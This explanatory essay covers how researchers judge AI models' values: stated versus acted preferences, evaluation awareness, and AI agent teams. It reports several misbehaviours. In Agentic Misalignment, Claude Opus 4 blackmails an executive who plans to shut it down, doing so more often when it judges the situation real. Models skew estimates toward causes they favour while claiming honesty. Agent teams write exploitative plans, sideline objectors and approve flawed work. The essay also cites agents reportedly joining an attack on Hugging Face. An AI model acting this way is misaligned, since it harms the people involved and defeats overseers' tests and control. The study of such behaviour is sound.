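A model could give the same answers under every wording and in every role and still not act on them. Likewise, a person may say in a survey that she would pay $50 a year to clean up a river, then refuse when a collector comes to the door. Economists have spent decades working out how far to trust such surveys, and *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) argues that their methods also suit language models.

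### Judging answers when nobody knows the right one

Economists use stated-preference surveys to value things that aren't sold in markets, such as cleaner water. Nobody knows the true values, so economists look for signs that an answer is credible. Most of these signs have a counterpart for models.

| Concept | Question about a person's answers | Question about a model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the survey describe the choice clearly? | Does the task ask what researchers think it asks, or could the model be recalling a published test? |
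| Theoretical validity | Do answers change as economic theory predicts? | Do answers respond to what should matter and ignore what shouldn't? |
| Convergent validity | Do different measures of the same value agree? | Do different prompts and formats lead to the same conclusion? |
| Criterion validity | Do people pay what they said they would? | Does the model act as it said it would? |
| Reliability | Do people repeat their answers? | Do results hold across repeats and versions of the model? |
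| Incentive compatibility | Does the format give people a reason to be honest? | Does the set-up reward saying what users want to hear? |
| Consequentiality | Do people think the survey will affect anything? | Does the model behave differently when it takes the stakes to be real? |

Alexander and Kling tried this approach on six models, using a published survey about water quality in American river basins. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for an improvement that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax for five years. A sensible adviser would recommend the improvement less often as the tax rose. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended it in all 600 answers, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. Yet when the researchers asked for the most a richer household should pay, the model's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. The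 model may have tended to favour a yes vote, which the researchers could have checked by swapping the order of the options.

The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of theoretical validity that the researchers could score. But for a household earning $75,000, their advice implied valuations about four and six times as high as those of survey respondents. Passing the tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but they could still be incorrect. A model could also pass by following a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income.

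Criterion validity is the hardest of these concepts to apply to a model. A person who hands over $50 can't spend it on anything else, so her payment is evidence of how much she wants the river cleaned. A model has no money of its own and gives up nothing when it recommends a tax. The nearest substitute is to compare what it says with what it does. Wang and colleagues made models start the task they chose, but a dull task is a burden only to a model that minds doing it, and the experiment was meant to test whether models mind.

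### What models endorse and what they choose

Many researchers compare the values a model endorses with its choices in detailed scenarios. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested 56 of Schwartz's values for every pairing of 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion. They asked a model whether it agreed with a value, then separately had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. When the value was social power and the topic was health, one action was to choose the family's doctor and make sure everyone went along with the decision.

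GPT-4o-mini had the best overall score for matching its actions to its stated values, at 0.56 out of 1, and GPT-3.5-turbo had the worst, at 0.18. Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for North American and European ones.

These F1 scores make the gap look larger than it is, because they leave out every case where a model endorsed a value and then acted on it. GPT-4o-mini's statements and actions conflicted in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15 percent. But it endorsed most values and usually chose the action that expressed them, so its statements and actions would have matched roughly 70 percent of the time by chance. Some of the conflicts may also come from faulty labels, because people with relevant cultural backgrounds judged only 88 percent of a sample of the actions to be correct.

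Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared general principles with particular choices. They measured the gap as the change in how often a model followed a principle:

D = |P(principle in a scenario) − P(principle in general)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine out of ten general questions but follows it in five out of ten scenarios, D is 0.4. Across 23 sets of prompts, D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

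Some of these changes are not inconsistencies. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a matching scenario, a car could avoid five pedestrians by hitting two other people, and someone could reasonably accept the first but not the second. Another question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The model then had to fill in "she" or "he" for a nurse, and even a model free of stereotypes would have to pick one. Wang and colleagues also object that the scenarios are hypothetical, so the choices don't reveal preferences in the economist's sense.

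According to Wang and colleagues, a 2026 study by Huang and others found that different models' stated values are almost identical, but that the models' behaviour often diverges from those values. If every model has the same stated values, they can't be used to predict how one model's behaviour will differ from another's.

### How a neutral answer changes the match

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the match between models' stated values and their choices depends heavily on whether the models may decline to choose. For each of 24 models, they ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once by asking the model which of two values mattered more and once from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They then correlated the two rankings.

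| Asked to compare values | Asked to resolve dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May say "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Generally much higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May say "equal" or "depends" | May say "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings. When models could answer neutrally while comparing values, only the comparisons where they had a clear priority remained, and the resulting ranking matched their choices in dilemmas better. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, so the second ranking was based on very few choices. The low correlations in the last row are therefore weak evidence that models act against their stated values. "It depends" may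 also be the best answer to a hard dilemma. The researchers did not test neutral answers in the dilemmas alone, so their results don't separate the effect of that change from the effect of allowing neutral answers in both.

They also gave each model its own ranking of values as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. If the mismatch arose because the model was not applying its ranking, this reminder should have improved the match. It rarely did, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

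### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

If a model's preferences motivate it, it might do better work when a preferred outcome depends on the result. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by offering models prizes drawn from the outcomes ranked by their fitted utilities. For the seven models tested, those utilities had predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

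Each model wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Two prompts were identical except for this prize, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. The higher-ranked prize might be saving 1,000 people of one religion, and the lower-ranked one saving a single person of another. Three other language models then compared the two entries without knowing the prizes.

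The researchers ran similar comparisons for other changes to the prompt.

| Entry written with | Compared with | Wins, leaving out ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred prize | A less preferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

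The plea for effort helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred prize did not reliably help in any. Widening the utility gap between the prizes made no reliable difference, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote an essay.

The models had room to improve, since adding the plea for effort led to better work even when both prompts offered to fund care at a children's hospital. Replacing the hospital with an outcome the model ranked highly, without adding a plea, did not improve the work. Preferred prizes may still have a small effect, because the interval reaches 53.6 percent and the judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs.

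Models produced worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. This complicates the conclusion that outcomes don't motivate models. The researchers chose harmful causes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid, instead of taking them from each model's ranking, but an aversion that comes from training can still be a value. The comparison prompt mentioned no sponsor, so the prompts differed in more than whether the prize was harmful. The poorer work might also be a partial refusal instead of a deliberate attempt to lose.

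### Preferences in advice and refusals

A second study found that preferences do predict some kinds of behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured five unnamed models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. They had the models compare recipients in pairs and, separately, rank half of them directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92. In new conversations, they asked the models for advice or gave them work that would benefit a recipient.

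| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between 36 recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients, correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, the reverse in one, no clear effect in two |
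| Completing longer tasks as an agent | No evidence of an effect |

Donation advice is the least demanding test, because asking a model which charity it prefers is very close to asking which one a user should support. A model that based both answers on the charities' reputations would produce the same high correlation. The model was also told that the user understood the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged it to use its own preferences.

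Refusals are more informative, since nobody asked the models to refuse more often for charities they ranked low. But a cautious model might both rank a charity low and refuse to advise on it because the charity is controversial. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing depending on the recipient. They said the choice was personal in 96 to 99 percent of refusals for their most preferred recipients, compared with 51 to 61 percent for their least preferred.

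Broad values seem to predict donations much less well. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Kovač and others in which models' measured values correlated at less than 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task. Psychologists have found a similar difference between general and specific attitudes in people. In a 1979 study by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard, women's attitudes to birth control in general correlated at only 0.08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years. Their attitudes to using the pill during those two years correlated at 0.57. A model's preference for one charity over another may therefore predict its advice about those charities well, even if its benevolence score predicts that advice poorly.

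Even a specific measure can fail to predict a closely related decision. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour men when selecting people for them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the final round of economic games, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff.

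### Is the quality of the work a fair test?

A surgeon may prefer some patients to others and still operate equally well on all of them, because she has a professional duty to do her best. A chatbot trained to help every user might likewise write equally good essays whatever the prize. Zhou and Ackerman's result may have occurred because chatbots have preferences about the prize but value doing good work more.

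Their prompts may also have encouraged models to ignore the prize, because each one told the model not to mention the sponsor and to focus solely on the task. However, the harmful prizes did affect the work under the same kind of prompt, so the instruction can't have made models ignore prizes altogether.

The quality of an essay also depends on ability and effort, while many values can be seen in judgements that could go either way. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' values influence such judgements. In one test, a user asked how many spots all the world's living giraffes have in total and mentioned a bet under which the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number, and to a bad one if not. Another version reversed the rule. Most of the models gave different estimates depending on which answer would help the good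 cause.

In one example, a donation would go to the good cause if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million spots. According to a summary of its reasoning, it began with 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. It described the bet as an attempt to manipulate its answer and repeatedly said it was giving an honest estimate.

This is good evidence that the stakes affected the estimates, because only the donation rule differed between prompts. It is weaker evidence that a value measured beforehand can predict behaviour, because the researchers inferred the models' moral values from the same biased estimates. Another of their tests avoids this circularity. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then separately asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended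 to pick the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could use to choose randomly.

Betley and colleagues also found, in an exploratory experiment, that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This conflicts with the results for essays and longer tasks, but it needs confirming. So far, the clearest effects of preferences are on advice, estimates and supposedly random picks, where a model can favour one side without doing worse work. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern, because they don't motivate models. That conclusion is too reassuring if the same preferences can bias the advice people rely on.

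### Values in real conversations

Researchers can avoid artificial tasks by studying what models do for ordinary users. In Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues examined 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept about 308,000 in which the answer called for judgement instead of just facts, then used a version of Claude to identify the values each response expressed. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or worthwhile that seemed to shape the response.

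"Values in the Wild" identified 3,307 distinct values in Claude's responses and sorted them into practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal groups. The most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Others depended on the topic. For example, Claude stressed healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events.

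Claude expressed these values in its responses, but they are not necessarily lasting tendencies of the model. It may often express professionalism because people ask it to write business emails. It also tended to repeat values that users had raised, which could come from sympathy, a habit of agreeing, or understanding the request. The researchers also noted that using Claude to label its own responses might favour values it was trained to express.

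Resistance may be more revealing, because the model departs from what the user wants. Claude strongly resisted users' values in about 3 percent of the conversations, often when someone asked for something harmful. But a rule about a particular topic could also explain such a refusal.

### When the users change but the model doesn't

An average from real conversations depends on who uses the model as well as on how it responds. Suppose some of a chatbot's users want help with work and the rest want advice about their personal lives. The chatbot expresses compassion in 10 percent of the work conversations and 60 percent of the personal ones.

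| Month | Share of work conversations | Share of personal conversations | Conversations expressing compassion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% |
| July | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35% |

A company that saw only the averages might think its chatbot had become more compassionate, even though the chatbot responds to each kind of user exactly as before.

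The average can even rise while the model expresses compassion less often in both kinds of conversation, a form of Simpson's paradox. If the rates in July had fallen to 8 percent for work and 55 percent for personal conversations, the overall figure would still have been 31.5 percent, above January's 20 percent.

The company can correct for the change by applying July's rates to January's mix of users. That gives 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 55% = 17.4%, which correctly shows a decline. The correction works only if the categories capture the differences that matter. If the personal conversations in July were mostly about bereavement and those in January mostly about dating, the rate for personal conversations could change even though the chatbot responded to each topic as before.

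The same problem affects comparisons between chatbots. One that attracts programmers may express less compassion than one that attracts lonely people, even if both would respond identically to the same request. Researchers can test this by giving both chatbots the same requests, but the chatbots may then detect the test.

### When a model takes the situation for a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it detects that researchers are testing it. If it then behaves differently, much as people may behave better when someone is watching, its measured values may not predict what it does in ordinary use. Surveys of values are especially easy to detect because users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between unrelated outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak.

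In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were tests. If shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models can therefore often recognise a test when asked, but the results don't show how often they consider the possibility unprompted, or whether recognising a test changes what they do.

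In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive who planned to shut the models down was having an affair. In one version, the prompt told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of cases where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of cases where it said it was a test.

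If the model's beliefs about whether the situation was real caused the difference, its average blackmail rate would depend on how convincing the test was. A model that recognised the test 80 percent of the time would commit blackmail in about 16 percent of cases (0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%), compared with 55 percent if it always believed the situation was real. But Lynch and colleagues did not control what the model believed, so some other feature of its reasoning might have led it both to call the situation real and to choose blackmail.

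Researchers can test whether a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour by altering that suspicion. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with the model, Anthropic reported that the model voiced such suspicion in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with the suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is better evidence of cause and effect, although suppressing the activity may have changed other things too. According to Betley and colleagues, recent Claude system cards report high honesty overall, but still with exceptions related to the model's awareness of evaluations and of how its answers will be graded.

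A model that behaves better in tests than elsewhere may be hiding its real values, or it may have learned to be careful in situations that resemble its safety training, without aiming to deceive anyone. In either case, a good test result is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

Evaluation awareness can also hide a preference instead of making a model look better. If the models in Zhou and Ackerman's competition thought the sponsor was fictional, they had no reason to write a better essay to save 1,000 lives. But the harmful prizes were equally fictional and still lowered the quality of the work, so disbelief probably isn't the whole explanation.

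One possible remedy is to make a model act as if it were in ordinary use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Tian Hua and colleagues trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code mainly when it identified a situation as a test. When they shifted its internal activity away from the pattern linked with tests, it wrote code more as it would for a real user. They could check this result because they had created the difference themselves. To check the method on an ordinary model, researchers would have to compare its altered behaviour with records of real use, after allowing for differences in what users ask.

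## Do groups of AI agents keep the values of their members?

Nearly all the studies of language models described so far tested one model at a time, but companies now also give jobs to teams of agents. One agent might plan the work, others might do parts of it, and another might check the result. Recent experiments suggest that a model's behaviour when tested alone does not reliably predict how a team will behave, even when every member of the team runs on that model.

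### One model, alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, directly tested whether a group's values can be inferred from the behaviour of individual agents. They define an AI organization as a group of agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards one goal. They gave 12 tasks to AI organizations and to single agents that used the same model. Their main results concern Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic trained to follow a published set of principles called a constitution.

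In ten of the tasks, the agents worked for a consultancy that had to write a plan for a client. Shen and colleagues based each task on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. It mentioned that its most profitable customers, who refinanced more and paid more late fees, often came from poorer households and minority communities. Agents with titles such as research director and web search intern emailed each other about the request, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of roles and had to imagine the discussion before writing its own proposal.

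The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a manager divided up the job and coders approved each other's work. One program had to pick 50 news articles to maximize views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers designed both tasks so that no program could fully meet both the business goal and the ethical one.

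Seven language models graded each of the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7, once for its business value and once for how well it followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution. For the software tasks, the researchers measured views and costs, and counted the false stories recommended and the sepsis cases missed.

On average, Opus 4.1 teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethical ones. A blog post on the study, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, gives scores for a bank task on a scale from 0 to 1. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested financial education instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes, automatically offering them refinancing, and keeping records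 that would help the bank defend the plan to regulators.

Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams for ethics on the seven-point scale. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals scored close to the maximum. When Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points. But this could skew the comparison. If single agents refused mainly on the most troubling tasks, their remaining proposals would come from milder ones and so look more ethical than the teams' proposals.

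Language models graded the proposals and might have rewarded cautious wording instead of cautious plans. The researchers therefore asked people to rate 74 of them by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters did not know whether a team or a single agent had written each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the language models. Without the 14 refusals in this sample, the human averages were 0.70 and 0.38.

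The human raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and only one of them rated each proposal, so we can't tell how often two raters would have agreed. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with the language models' scores. The automatic scores are therefore better evidence of the average difference between teams and single agents than of the merits of any one proposal.

### The gap depends on the model

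Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
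| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The newer model almost closed the gap between teams and single agents for the consultancy and for sepsis treatment. On the news task, its single agents and its teams both scored about 0.21 higher for ethics than those of Opus 4.1, so the gap was just as large. A company that tested only single agents would have missed the remaining gap.

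A small average gap can also hide rare failures. Some Opus 4.5 teams produced proposals with very low ethics scores on two consultancy tasks, one about a car plant in Detroit and one about public sentiment before an election.

The results for three other models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, so its teams could not score much lower. GPT-5-Mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, and its teams were worse at business than its single agents.

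OpenAI did not train its models on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published specification. They found a gap in only some tasks. They caution that they don't know whether OpenAI trained these particular models to follow that specification.

The blog post says that some AI organizations are no less ethical than single agents. Its title uses "can be" where the paper has "are", and "can be" better fits the results from five models. The researchers add that they studied only two kinds of work, and that an enforcement action is a rough guide to whether something is wrong.

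### How a team can lose sight of an ethical problem

To find out why the teams did worse, Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages. Dividing the work seems to have narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents who had to search the web or project the bank's revenue did so without considering whom the plan might harm. An agent working alone saw the whole request and almost always discussed the ethics.

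Some agents with broader roles did object. Their colleagues ignored the emails, carried on with their own tasks, and in some cases left the objectors out of later messages. Other agents saw the problem but only added caveats or advice on legal compliance, and left the harmful plan in place. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents trained to be helpful tend to go along with each other's requests. Concern for vulnerable borrowers could therefore be common in the team's emails but almost absent from its proposal.

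On the news task, one agent in a team promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, but another had written code that ranked stories higher if they were likely to be false. Of the 50 articles this program recommended, 44 contained misinformation, compared with 10 for a single agent's program. The team's choices got 4.1 million views, and the single agent's got 2.7 million.

Those recommendations alone don't show that the team valued views above truth, because the code may have been a mistake by an agent that misunderstood what the misinformation score was for. A researcher could check by making false stories unpopular, a test similar to the causal test for collective agency. A team that was pursuing views would then stop recommending false stories, but this program would continue.

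Reviewers did not reliably catch such problems. In another run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had already written a more balanced method for the same system but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve the work. The researchers compare this to the social-psychology concept of diffusion of responsibility, where each person assumes that someone else will act.

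These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the gap. Researchers could test whether divided work causes the problem by keeping the same team but showing every agent the full request and every objection.

### Remedies that did not reliably work

Peer approval wasn't enough to prevent the gap. Every software team had it, so the results don't show whether teams without it would have done even worse.

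Changing the organisation chart made little difference either. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, each with 3 to 16 agents. Some were hierarchies, some had everyone at the same level, and some routed messages through a central agent. The agents' instructions mattered more. Proposals became less ethical as the researchers told a larger share of the agents to ignore ethics. Using a better-behaved model helped on most tasks but did not narrow the gap on the news task.

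*Artificial organisations* takes a more hopeful view of structure. It argues that human institutions get reliable results from unreliable people by separating their duties and having them check each other, and that designers of AI systems should do the same. In its example system for writing documents, one agent drafts the text and another checks that the facts are supported.

The teams that did poorly in Shen and colleagues' study also had separate duties and peer review. One difference is that the fact-checker has a definite fault to look for, while the software team's reviewers were coders who had their own work to do and no specific duty to look for ethical problems. A reviewer with that duty might do better, but it is harder to check whether a lending plan exploits people than whether a source supports a sentence.

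### Bias in a group of unbiased agents

A group can also develop a leaning that none of its members shows at the start. Ashery and colleagues showed this with the naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). Two agents each pick a name and succeed if the names match. They then play with other partners, remembering recent rounds. No agent sees the whole population, but they eventually settle on a shared name.

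In some cases, agents showed no preference between names on their first move, yet their populations tended to settle on one name more often than the others. The bias appeared only once agents had different memories of past rounds. The results held when the researchers changed the prompt or the names, and also with models that had not been fine-tuned. Ashery and colleagues stress that a population can settle on a convention without this bias, and that the bias affects only which name the population is likely to choose.

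A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose half of a large population says M and half says Q. Agents who match their partner keep their letter. After a mismatch, those who said M switch 30 percent of the time, but those who said Q switch only 20 percent of the time. Let q be the share of agents who say Q. If pairs form at random, a share q(1 − q) of all agents say M and meet a partner who says Q, and an equal share say Q and meet a partner who says M. The change in q each round is therefore:

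0.3q(1 − q) − 0.2q(1 − q) = 0.1q(1 − q)

Q starts from an even split and passes 90 percent after about 22 rounds. A researcher who asked each agent for its opening choice would have found no bias.

She could have discovered the bias by testing agents one at a time, if she had given each an invented history of mismatches and recorded how often it switched. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on tests in which the agent has no memory, and weaker evidence that a group's behaviour can't be predicted by any test of its members. Favouring one name over another is also not much of a value, although the same process might affect choices that matter more.

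In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment to argue that researchers cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone. But they caution that it involved only two competing conventions and agents that were otherwise alike. Agents working for different users, with conflicting goals, might settle on a convention less easily or not at all.

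### Changing the members' values

Other researchers have varied the agents' values to see how this affected the group. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents with three factories. Each day, every agent chose a factory to work in, received an equal share of what it produced and used about one unit of resources to stay alive. Agents could also send messages, give each other resources, attack each other or add to the population.

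Resources were scarce by design. At the start, the factories together could produce at most 25 units a day, about what 25 agents consumed. Extra workers raised a factory's output but lowered each worker's share, so an agent could gain from having fewer colleagues. Under the researchers' formula, a factory with a maximum output of 10 units would produce 5 with six workers and about 8.6 with twelve, so each worker's share would fall from 0.83 to 0.72 units.

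Zhang and colleagues used instructions to strengthen or suppress one of Schwartz's ten values in every agent. They then measured the average population over the whole simulation as a proportion of its starting size. The effects differed greatly between values:

- Suppressing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly, while strengthening either made it more stable.
- Strengthening power or stimulation kept the population low.
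- Suppressing tradition produced a brief boom before the population settled.
- Changing conformity made almost no difference.

They also tried changing only some of the agents. Suppressing benevolence changed the outcome abruptly at about 25 percent of agents, while strengthening power had its sharpest effect at about 75 percent. As in threshold models, a group's outcome could depend on whether a minority was large enough. The researchers tested only five proportions, 25 percentage points apart, so the locations of these tipping points are rough.

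Members' values clearly affected the community, but an observer would struggle to infer those values from what happened to it. If a minority who lacked benevolence ruined the community, a visitor might wrongly conclude that most residents had been selfish. A lack of concern for security could cause the same collapse. The rankings of values might look different in a richer world, where members would have less reason to attack one another.

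### Were the single agents aligned to begin with?

A sceptic can reply that a team doesn't lose its members' values if the members never firmly held them. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that none of the studies reviewed there, including Shen and colleagues', establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies also define "aligned" differently. De Marzo and others, for example, count an agent as aligned if it follows its own default opinion, and they found that pressure to conform can drive a population towards the opposite opinion.

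The point applies fairly strongly to the consultancy and the software team, because Shen and colleagues define misalignment as a departure from what the single agent does. The single agent therefore counts as aligned, whatever its faults. When single Opus 4.1 agents agreed to write a consultancy proposal, their ethics scores averaged 5.75 out of 7, which is good but not perfect. The single agent's news program recommended ten false stories, though the instructions allowed at most two.

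A further experiment suggests that single agents held some values more firmly than others. When the researchers changed the instructions to encourage agents to ignore ethics, single agents did about as badly as teams on the news task. On the sepsis task, single agents still refused to discharge patients in life-threatening ways, while teams were more willing to do so. The single agents' concern about misinformation seems to have depended heavily on their instructions, so teamwork on the news task may have exposed an existing weakness. They held their concern for patients more firmly, so the teams' behaviour on the sepsis task is better evidence that working together can weaken a value.

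The roles may also explain part of the gap. A model told to act as a cost analyst is playing a different character from the default assistant, and may neglect ethics even when it works alone. Researchers could test this by giving a single agent the analyst's instructions and its narrow share of the work. If it behaved as it did in the team, the emails and approvals would not explain why it didn't raise ethical concerns.

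It is still unsafe to predict a team's conduct from a single agent's. A company that relied on the single agent's refusals would have been wrong about what the team would write, whether the team lost a value or revealed that the model never really had it.

### What to measure in a team and in its members

A company that plans to use a team of AI agents needs to test that team with its actual roles, tools and ways of communicating. Lee and colleagues argue that a planner, an executor and a reviewer serving one goal form a single unit, because none has aims of its own to pursue against the others. On that view, the natural place to look for the team's priorities is the finished proposal or program, much as a firm's decisions are better evidence of its priorities than its staff's opinions.

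Researchers can't tell from the finished product how the team arrived at it, so they also need to track what happens to objections. They could record how many agents noticed a problem, how many colleagues read the warning and whether it changed the result. If nobody noticed the problem, the team needs different agents or instructions, but if some agents objected and were ignored, they need a way to stop the work.

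A company should also repeat its tests, because some Opus 4.5 teams did very badly even though the average gap was small. It should vary the order of the agents as well as the mix. Großmann describes work by Bajaj and others in which changing the order substantially altered the group's decisions, although the models and prompts stayed the same. Relying on the agents' messages alone can also mislead. In a study by Nakamura and others that Großmann also describes, agents that privately discussed colluding did not always collude.

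The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group of agents may lack safety properties that its members have, such as being easy to monitor or correct. The group may also have dangerous capabilities that no member has. Testing each member separately can't rule these out, because they exist only when the agents combine their work.

Tests of single agents are still useful. The choice of model affected the ethics gap far more than how the agents were organised, and GPT-4.1's poor scores when working alone were a fair indication of how its teams would behave. Single agents are also cheaper to test and make causes easier to isolate. A researcher can give one agent a role, a history of failed rounds or a message from a colleague who wants approval, and see how its answer changes.

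Such tests can also show how often an agent misbehaves, which matters more as teams grow. If each agent takes a harmful action in 1 percent of runs, the chance that at least one of 100 independent agents does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Agents who read each other's messages are not independent, so the true figure for a team could be quite different, and one agent's lapse may prompt others. A test of one copy also cannot settle what every other copy will do. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.
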